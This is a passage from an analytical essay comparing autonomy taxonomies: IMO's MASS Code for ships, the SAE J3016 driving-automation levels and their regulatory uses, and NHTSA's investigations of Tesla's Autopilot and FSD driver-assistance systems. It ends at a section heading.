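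Friedman also asks whether remote operation has to involve a human, since systems on board and ashore might communicate directly with each other. The adopted code defines a remote operator as a qualified person, but it also allows software to perform or supervise functions and does not require that software to be on the ship. A program ashore could therefore supervise a program on board for hours, as long as a human master could still intervene. The company would have to record this arrangement in its description of the mode, so the flag state would at least know about it.

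### The price of judging each ship separately

Approval under the code takes much more work than assigning a degree. It has five steps, from preliminary design through testing to operation. The required documents include a risk assessment, a summary of how humans and machines share the tasks, an analysis of every departure from existing rules, a test plan and the test reports. Simulation can support the full-scale tests but cannot replace them. Kasimatis expects projects to still be assessed case by case, each with its own documented argument for approval. DNV sells help with such arguments, so it has some interest in the outcome, but the code's list of required documents also supports this expectation.

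IMO reduces the burden by scaling the level of detail to a ship's complexity, novelty and risk. The system still depends on flag states that can judge the evidence. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records concern that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee these ships effectively. Owners can choose where to register, so some may look for a flag state that applies less scrutiny. A ship that changes flag loses its certificate, and the new state must be satisfied before issuing another, but this offers little protection if the new state is lenient.

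Even a capable flag state will find some of the questions hard. *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, by IMarEST, the professional institute for marine engineers, identifies the operational design domain as the clearest difficulty, because almost every other requirement depends on it. An engineer has to decide which measurements define the boundary, how the ship will detect that it is approaching it, and what would prove that the fallback is safe. This is demanding for a coastal survey vessel and considerably harder for a harbour tug surrounded by crewed traffic. The code replaces a vague question about the ship with several precise ones, but these can still be difficult to answer, so the code does not by itself make classification more reliable.

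IMarEST also warns that operators, suppliers, classification societies and regulators might each translate the code into their own taxonomy. Preventing this is one of the best reasons to have a common scale. The institute proposes a shared engineering interpretation of each requirement, open to every supplier, rather than a return to the degrees.

All this may be practical for shipping because there are still few crewless or remotely operated ships and each one is expensive. A regulator of AI agents would face many more products, some of which change every week, and could hardly put each one through five steps of approval.

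### The missing label

The code has no short phrase for describing a ship to an outsider, and people still use the old degrees of autonomy. In *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, published on the shipping news site gCaptain, Morgan (2026) reported that the code "covers four degrees of autonomy", listed them, and praised the code for addressing all four, although it had replaced degrees with functions. Much of the rest of the article is accurate, including its account of the master's duties.

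Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, objected to this habit less than three weeks later. A port or a pilot can't tell from a degree who has authority during the approach or how control will pass between ship and shore. Shahbakhsh is right about the code. But the article's alternative is to examine a ship under 15 headings, from its functions and operational envelope to its connectivity and emergency response. That is too much for a journalist who has one sentence to describe the ship, so journalists will still write "Degree Three".

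Some people also want levels as a basis for deciding liability. According to IMO, one state at the May session wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability (which does not depend on fault) for ships with "higher levels of autonomy". The adopted preamble does not mention liability, and the code contains no levels that a court or legislature could tie it to.

The safety certificate is a partial substitute. It has tick boxes for nine subjects, including navigation, fire protection and mooring, and the flag state ticks those for which the ship relies on the code. A port official can see from the certificate that navigation is ticked, but has to read the attached record to find out whether a person or a program is steering.

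### The timetable to a mandatory code

The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a mandatory version will follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. An "experience-building phase" will come first, in which states and companies will report how the voluntary code works in practice.

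The working group ran out of time in May before discussing a framework for the experience-building phase. IMO reports that several delegations thought the schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The group accepted that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, which it may revisit.

The committee's next session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The committee plans to re-establish the working group there; design the missing framework, a standard report template and a data repository; and prepare detailed requests for the specialist sub-committees that will review the code.

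## The six levels of driving automation and how law took them up

IMO dropped its four degrees after using them for one review, but the car industry still uses its six levels. SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, issued them in January 2014 in a document known as J3016. It largely adopted the levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had published the year before, and added a sixth at the top for full automation.

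The current text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The British Standards Institution lists the 2021 ISO/SAE edition as current but under review.

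### How SAE sorts a feature

J3016 sorts features, such as adaptive cruise control or automated parking. It starts from what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything somebody has to do from moment to moment to drive in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, signalling and so on. Choosing a destination is not part of it. The level then depends on four questions:

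1. Does the system steer or control speed, and does it do both at once?
2. Does it also watch the road and respond to whatever happens there?
3. Does it handle the fallback when something fails or conditions change?
4. Does it work only in certain conditions (its operational design domain)?

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
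| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
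| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A feature counts toward a car's level only if it does its part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0, however good its emergency braking is.

The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is still driving, however much help they get. From Level 3 up, the system does the whole driving task while it is switched on. SAE calls such a system an automated driving system, or ADS.

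### One motorway feature at three levels

A hypothetical feature keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but only on motorways. It is at least Level 2 because it steers and controls speed at the same time. If it copes with ordinary traffic but might miss a ladder lying in the road, the driver has to watch for one, so the feature stays at Level 2 even if the driver may take both hands off the wheel.

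The maker then improves the sensors and software until the system can respond to anything it is likely to encounter on a motorway, including ladders. When a sensor fails or the motorway ends, it alerts the driver and keeps driving for several seconds while they take over. This makes it a Level 3 system, so the driver may stop watching the road but must remain able to respond. Rødseth and Wennersberg would ask whether the warning time is longer than the time the driver needs to take over. SAE's requirement is about as vague as the IMO's "ample". It calls for "sufficient time" and gives no figure beyond "at least several seconds".

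At Level 4 the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if the driver does not respond, wherever the feature is meant to work. If it can pull onto a hard shoulder but needs the driver on a bridge that has none, it is still Level 3. The maker could design a better car, or it could exclude such bridges from the operational design domain, so that the car hands over or pulls in before it reaches one. Excluding the bridges might raise almost the same car to Level 4, even though the feature would work in fewer places.

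The three versions can also look identical from outside, because the levels differ in what the maker has promised and what it expects of the driver. Suppose the driver falls asleep and the car stops in its lane. Some Level 2 cars do this when the driver shows no sign of supervising. A Level 3 car may do it when the driver doesn't respond to its request to take over, and SAE treats that stop as a "failure mitigation strategy", separate from the Level 3 feature itself. A Level 4 car may do it as its normal fallback.

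### What SAE says about the levels

SAE assigns levels to features and recommends against calling a vehicle "automated" or "autonomous". One car may have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, and it is at Level 0 when the driver switches them all off. SAE makes an exception for vehicles meant to drive themselves on every trip, because the feature's level is then effectively the vehicle's level. The Engadget article *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) is therefore close enough to the standard in giving Waymo's robotaxis a level. The rest of the headline, "to be a Level 5", is further from the standard because it implies that Level 5 is the next step after Level 4.

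SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and do not rank the levels by merit, technical sophistication or order of arrival. In its example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, although a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

SAE says its levels are not a ranking, but the same document refers to "lower" and "upper" levels and to "a step-wise progression through the levels". From Level 1 to Level 4, each step gives the system another part of the driver's work. The levels therefore rank how much of the driving the system takes over, though SAE is right that they do not rank how well it drives.

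Third, and most important to a regulator, SAE says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", based on the manufacturer's design intent. In SAE's view, no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. Neither poor performance nor misuse automatically changes the level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the fallback. A prototype intended as Level 4 remains Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it, so a company cannot properly call it Level 2 on that basis.

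SAE describes the levels as "technical rather than legal", but it also lists settling the scope of laws and regulations among their purposes. These statements are compatible because SAE offers the levels as a vocabulary and a way to decide which products a rule covers, and doesn't claim that they determine who pays for a crash. A legislature has to decide who pays separately, as Britain did by creating new legal roles.

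### Permits, crash reports and standards

The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. That policy was guidance, but in California a company's legal duties depend on the level of automation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the testing and deployment of autonomous vehicles. An earlier wording of its deployment rules, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.02*, defined an "autonomous vehicle" as one that meets the J3016 definition of Level 3, 4 or 5, which excludes Level 2 cars. Under the DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8*, a company may deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads only after the department approves its permit application.

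Features above that boundary face extra requirements in California. The state's 2026 rules require a light vehicle to accumulate at least 100,000 miles before commercial driverless service, and a heavy one 1,000,000 miles, according to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog. Companies must test first with a driver and then without one, and they need a modified permit if they change the automation level. A company that wants to avoid these requirements has a reason to design its feature as Level 2, or at least to describe it that way. Under J3016, the level depends mostly on the company's own description of its intent.

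California's old definition also departed from SAE's advice. SAE rejects the word "autonomous", and it calls a car with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature a "conventional vehicle" because a human has to drive it for part of every trip. California's definition would probably have made the same car an "autonomous vehicle". California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, is closer to the standard because it defines an "automated driving system feature" by its level and its operational design domain.

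The level only determines whether a company needs a permit. After that, the regulator can use facts that the level doesn't cover. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced powers to restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speed, and the weather its vehicles may drive in.

The federal crash-reporting order starts at a lower level, covering Level 2 driver assistance as well as Levels 3 to 5. It doesn't cover a car whose only automation is adaptive cruise control (Level 1) unless the maker adds continuous steering that works at the same time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, served the order on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

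NHTSA amended the order for the third time in April 2025, effective that June. Companies must now report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly, and NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for the less severe crashes that involve an ADS. So the boundary between Levels 1 and 2 helps determine whether a company must report at all, and the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 affects which crashes it must report. California's rules depend only on the second boundary because they apply to cars that drive themselves, while NHTSA's order also covers systems that a person must supervise.

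China defines the levels of driving automation in one standard and sets binding safety requirements in another. The grading standard is recommended, and the industry ministry proposed it and 11 carmakers and suppliers helped draft it, according to 天天值得买's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026), an article on the news portal Sina. The safety standard for autonomous driving systems that the ministry announced in August is mandatory, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

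### What critics object to

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the criticism of J3016 and adds some of its own. One criticism, from Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), is that the scale makes automation look like a linear progression in which machines take over human tasks one by one and more automation is always better. The suppliers ZF and Mobileye have advertised systems as "L2+", which is some evidence for this, because the plus sign only makes sense if Level 3 is above Level 2 and worth approaching.

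Another objection is that the levels classify a system by the work it leaves to the human. Level 2 means the driver has to watch, but it indicates little about how much the system can detect. A simple system that follows painted lines and a sophisticated one that handles city junctions get the same level if both need supervision, although drivers may be much more tempted to stop supervising the sophisticated one.

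The scheme also handles cooperation between driver and system poorly. Steckhan and colleagues argued in 2022 that it implies an "all or nothing" approach to human control. It doesn't fit cars in which the driver and the system steer together, each sensing the other's corrections through the wheel. Inagaki and Sheridan found in 2019 that Level 3 does not capture the driver's actual authority and involvement. Some researchers have suggested adapting Sheridan's own ten-level scale from 1978 instead, but Kim and colleagues report that it also causes confusion.

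For a regulator, the strongest objection seems to be that the level number leaves out speed, place and severity. Level 4 includes both a valet feature that moves slowly around a car park and a feature that drives on a motorway. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it has 144 times as much at 120 km/h as at 10 km/h. SAE concedes part of the objection, saying that who drives and where are separate matters, which it "collapses" into one scale for simplicity. It also says that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both the level and the operational design domain. Few people quote both, and a regulator who has both must still work out how bad a crash would be.

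Kim and colleagues also cite a survey finding that 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car before the first Level 3 car was on sale there. Product names and advertising probably influenced that belief more than J3016 did. People see the levels in news stories and advertisements, but Kim and colleagues found no mention of them when they read the owners' manuals of Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise.

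Their other evidence is more limited. It comes mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven experts in Europe, which can suggest ways people use the levels but can't show how common those uses are.

### The defence

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, answered many of these complaints in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). She called the standard a convention that "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and coherent, and pointed out that people could not have these arguments without its vocabulary.

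This is a good defence, because "self-driving" had been used for cars with no driver, for cars whose occupants were not driving, and for cars that automated any part of the task. An engineer and a lawyer could easily have agreed about a "self-driving car" while picturing different machines. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, likewise presents common terminology as the standard's original contribution, with more attention to human roles coming later. Kim and colleagues accept the benefit to communication and admit that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

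Wendling also insisted that "Level 2-Plus" does not exist. Either the person has to keep paying attention or they do not, and a system that drives by itself "except sometimes it screws up" is not an ADS. This strict boundary is useful because drivers need to know whether they may look away, and it is dangerous to tell them a system is "nearly Level 3". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, describes a level together with its operational design domain as the developer's promise to the public, which is probably the best way to understand a level.

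Many errors come from misquotation. Inside Global Tech's summary of the federal order gave adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as examples of Level 2. Adaptive cruise control on its own is Level 1, and SAE leaves lane-keeping assistance out of the levels because it intervenes only momentarily. Kim and colleagues put lane-keeping assistance at Level 1, although what they describe, keeping the car centred, is closer to SAE's "lane centering". Since technology lawyers and transport researchers make these mistakes, car buyers are likely to make them too.

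Wendling replied that J3016 is an engineering document and "not really aimed at the general public". But under SAE's own guiding principles, it should be useful in "law, media, and public discourse". SAE chose to number the levels from 0 to 5 and to include the public in its audience, so it bears some responsibility when people read the numbers as a ranking.

Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the numbers, at least for the public, with a few names such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. Drivers would learn more from these names than from "Level 2", but the names would still form a scale from less automation to more.

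### Reliable assignment and stability

An assessor who has the maker's design documents can assign J3016 levels fairly reliably. The questions are clear, and two engineers who know what a feature is meant to do will usually agree. Outsiders can assign levels much less reliably because, according to SAE, nobody can determine the answers by observation. A regulator who suspects that a "Level 2" feature belongs at a different level has to investigate what the company intended.

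Companies have also misclassified their own systems. According to NHTSA, firms classified Level 2 systems as ADS "and vice versa" in crash reports that earlier versions of its order legally required them to file. The agency has been working with them to correct the data.

Remote help makes it even harder to assign a level. In Wendling's example, a driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is Level 3 if someone in an operations centre steers it past with a joystick, but Level 4 if they send it instructions and it steers itself. The 2021 text seems less strict. It allows a Level 4 vehicle to have a remote driver, provided the vehicle does not depend on one for the fallback. Its example is a delivery vehicle that parks itself after a fault and then goes home under remote control. A car that can stop safely behind the double-parked vehicle by itself could therefore arguably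 stay at Level 4, even if a remote driver then steers it past.

A feature keeps its level until the maker redesigns it, but a car's level can change whenever the driver presses a button. NHTSA now sorts ADS crashes by the system engaged just before the crash. This follows SAE's approach and requires a record of which system was on.

The definitions can also change. California's earlier wording adopted J3016 "as may be revised", so a committee of engineers could have changed the reach of a state rule by editing its own document. The 2021 edition did change how the levels apply, allowing Level 3 for vehicles designed to operate without a driver on board, a category that SAE had previously limited to Levels 4 and 5.

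A feature's level is stable largely because it doesn't depend on how people behave. If half the owners of a Level 3 car slept at the wheel, the feature would still be Level 3, even though half of those cars would have no working fallback.

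## Driver-supervised cars: when a low level hides a high risk

Level 2 relies on human behaviour even more than Level 3 does, because the driver has to supervise all the time, not only when the car asks for help. Tesla's driver-assistance systems are the best-documented test of whether drivers manage this. The older system, Autopilot, combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets, turning at junctions and responding to traffic lights.

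Tesla classifies both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) as Level 2. InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Under Review By California's DMV For Claims About FSD* pointed out that this in theory makes them the same kind of product as General Motors' Super Cruise. On a good day FSD does nearly all the driving, but it is Level 2 because the level depends on what the maker leaves to the human, and Tesla tells the driver to watch the road and step in. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the driver of a Level 2 car stays fully responsible for driving it and obeying traffic law, which presumably includes stopping at a red light when the software doesn't. If Tesla dropped the instruction to supervise and promised that the car would handle the driving by itself, the same software would become Level 3 or 4.

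### The reports Tesla did not have to file

In California, a company had to file much more paperwork if its cars counted as autonomous. A company needs a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and the police can remove a car that runs on autonomous technology without one. If the state decided that FSD was autonomous, Tesla would also have to report every crash on public roads, even those under manual control (Insurance Journal, 2022). The state publishes these reports, along with data on disengagements, which occur when the automation gives up control or the driver takes it back.

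Tesla asked the DMV to exempt the test version, FSD Beta, because a driver had to supervise it at all times. The DMV agreed, Electrek reported. State Senator Lena Gonzalez then wrote to the department to ask whether the beta trials endangered the public, and the DMV replied that it was "revisiting" the decision.

A company that tested a prototype with trained employees at the wheel had to report each time one of them took over for safety. Because of the exemption, Tesla did not have to report its drivers' interventions, even though it was giving unfinished software to ordinary customers.

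Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, called this kind of thing a "linguistic loophole" in the DMV's rules, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022). Smith pointed to SAE's rule about prototypes with test drivers. Tesla had given people reason to believe both that FSD Beta was a prototype of a car that would drive itself and that it was a finished product that would always need a driver. The prototype arguably belonged at Level 4 from the start, while the finished product was Level 2.

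Federal law closes part of the gap. NHTSA's standing order covers crashes with Level 2 systems but not disengagements, so nobody outside Tesla can count how often drivers took over to prevent a crash. The crash reports also leave out a good deal. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a fatal crash in which Tesla reported its driver assistance as engaged and the public record was redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found the same problem in three more cases in November.

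### What NHTSA found in the crash files

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas with Autosteer on encountered stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, for example because the other vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three types. The table's last column gives the early crashes among cars that already had Tesla's recall fix, from NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

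| Type of crash | Reported up to August 2023 | With the recall fix installed, by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 9 |
| The car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 6 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to, while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were of the first type. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was five seconds or more in 59 cases, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those. At 110 km/h a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds, which is normally enough to brake hard or change lane. Yet in 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's actions, 82% of drivers either didn't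 brake or braked less than a second before impact.

NHTSA found that most of these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement but still crashed. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reported that in 11 of the earlier crashes, the drivers had their hands on the wheel and took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, had already criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" in 2020, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*.

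NHTSA had to determine whether the car's checks let inattentive drivers carry on, and these crash files establish that they do. The files don't show what share of Autopilot users stop paying attention, because they leave out drivers who look up and brake for the fire engine in time.

The design also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the competing systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed on their own. In a detailed review of 55 crashes that followed an accidental override, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. These drivers probably thought the car was still steering. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver, and said this mismatch created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and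 what the car could do.

### The recall and the review of the recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had built for the US with Autopilot. It accepted in the recall filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update enlarged the warnings on some models, checked the driver more strictly just after activation and near traffic controls off the highway, and suspended Autopilot for a week for people who repeatedly ignored the alerts. It also offered a setting that switched off automatic steering and cruise control together, so that a driver who cancelled one by accident would feel the car slow down.

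Four months later NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) objected that the owner had to opt in to one part of the remedy, the combined switch-off, and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's testers could even change the setting while driving. With the cabin camera covered, they could not detect any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that "Tesla tried to do the least possible remedy".

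The 20 crashes in the table are weaker evidence against the fix than they look. NHTSA had not yet received the mileage data it needed to calculate a crash rate, and no plausible update would have prevented every crash. The optional switch-off is harder to excuse, because a driver who doesn't realise that Autosteer can cancel silently is unlikely to look for the menu that prevents it.

### Why people are bad at watching

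Psychologists call what these drivers did automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than the task requires because the system usually works. It isn't quite laziness, because someone who checks a machine five hundred times and finds nothing wrong has correctly learned that it rarely fails, and that knowledge makes them slower on the next check.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for a month and filmed them driving. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and ten drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control only. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist, such as handling a phone or letting go of the wheel. Ten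 drivers is a small group, but they drove on real roads in their own daily traffic, and a one-hour test would not have shown the change.

Making drivers watch the road does not always prevent crashes. In the test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), participants supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Apparently, they saw it but expected the car to avoid it.

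This suggests that a better cabin camera won't solve the problem, because a camera can check where the driver's eyes point but not what the driver expects to happen next. The 28% is probably not a reliable guide to crash rates on a motorway, since some participants may have trusted the researchers not to let them hit anything hard on a test track. The mechanism does, however, closely fit NHTSA's files.

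For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take back control when there was no emergency, sometimes while they were reading. They took from about 2 to 26 seconds. People can respond faster when they have to, and studies that stage an emergency report much shorter averages. But Rødseth and Wennersberg's criterion depends on the longest takeover time, so an average of a few seconds gives little reassurance.

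### Names, promises and the inquiries into FSD

Drivers also get their expectations from the product's name. NHTSA noted that competitors use words such as "assist" or "team", while "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. The California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver assistance (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's website had also promised short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

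Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek (2026). The judge was not persuaded and called the naming part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It dropped the disputed Autopilot marketing by February 2026 and avoided the suspension.

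The company had told the DMV that FSD was not autonomous because a driver supervised it, but had told customers something closer to the opposite. FSD's J3016 level made the statement to the DMV defensible. J3016 has no rules on advertising, so it did not limit what the company told customers.

NHTSA took up the same contradiction in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July. The agency listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implies more automation than the system has. In one, a user asks whether it is now possible to text while FSD drives, and Musk answers, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Another recommends making espresso on the road and includes a video of a driver who does so and talks about taking a nap. NHTSA also asked Tesla to identify every activity that is acceptable at the wheel.

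The letter is part of an investigation of FSD in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. In the cases that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla calculated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March to the stage that usually comes before a recall, and it now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

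A car can alert the driver late and still qualify as Level 2, because the driver is supposed to be watching anyway. The delay still matters because the driver can't easily tell what the cameras have stopped detecting.

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns 58 incidents in which FSD ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or broke other traffic laws. Fourteen of them ended in crashes. NHTSA wants to know whether some of these manoeuvres happen so suddenly that they "forestall the driver's supervision". If a car stops at a red light and then drives into the junction, even an alert driver may have about a second to understand what is happening. NHTSA issued its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) in December.

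By late 2026, NHTSA was also investigating a June crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Model 3 reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. Two newer cases concern Tesla's driverless cars, which have no supervising driver to blame. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how Tesla certified a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis.

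Not every inquiry has gone against Tesla. In July, NHTSA closed an inquiry into sudden braking that covered 695,000 cars, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard but said this did not prove there was no defect.

### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and struck a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

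The "Level 2" label does not settle liability, or McGee would have borne all of it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the fault on McGee and one-third on Tesla. AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* mentions the $329 million verdict, which consisted of $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed about $243 million, which was a third of the compensation and all the punitive damages.

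Tesla argued that McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee's use of the accelerator weakens the plaintiffs' case. But Tesla's recall filing says Autosteer is meant for controlled-access highways, and the car let McGee use it on a road that wasn't one. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. One jury's division of blame doesn't bind the next, but a manufacturer can no longer assume that calling the driver responsible will keep it out of court.

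### Ten seconds' notice

At Level 3 the driver can stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply, turns SAE's vague "sufficient time" into a procedure for automated lane-keeping on motorways. The car issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop, though a severe failure can justify starting sooner. The car must also keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to respond, so the driver may not sleep.

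The regulation originally capped such systems at 60 km/h and later allowed up to 130 km/h. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at the lower speed and 360 metres at the higher one. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have missed the ten-second deadline, but the system is designed to make this survivable by stopping the car. Stopping in a live motorway lane is also dangerous, and the danger increases with the speed of the traffic behind.

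Few people ever bought a Level 3 car. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a Level 3 traffic-jam system in Japan from March 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at first only for motorway traffic below 60 km/h, and later offered it in California and Nevada. In January 2026 the newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because of high costs and weak demand, and concentrate on more capable Level 2 systems.

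That decision made commercial sense, partly because of the levels. To sell a Level 3 car, the maker had to prove that the car could handle a traffic jam, and then take on the driving. It could instead sell a Level 2 system for city streets at any legal speed, while the customer officially remained the driver. The Level 2 car is probably riskier, despite its lower level.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla responds that its cars crash less often. Its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025 lists one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it and a US average of one per 702,000 miles.

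NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives crash data only when an airbag or similar device goes off, and that airbags deploy in just 18% of crashes recorded by US police. A damaged antenna or missing phone signal can also keep Tesla from learning of even a severe crash. During the low-visibility investigation, Tesla described limits in its data that NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting.

These gaps affect Teslas with and without Autopilot, so they can't easily explain a sixfold difference between the two. Road type probably explains much more of it, since people use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Drivers also tend to take over when conditions get difficult. Comparisons with the US average are further complicated because Teslas are newer than the typical American car. A fair test would match road, weather, car and driver, but Tesla's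 quarterly figures aren't matched on any of these.

Still, NHTSA's investigation does not prove that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. The agency found a pattern of avoidable crashes and a defect behind them. Without better data, nobody can rule out that Autopilot also prevents a larger number of other crashes.

### Was it the taxonomy's fault?

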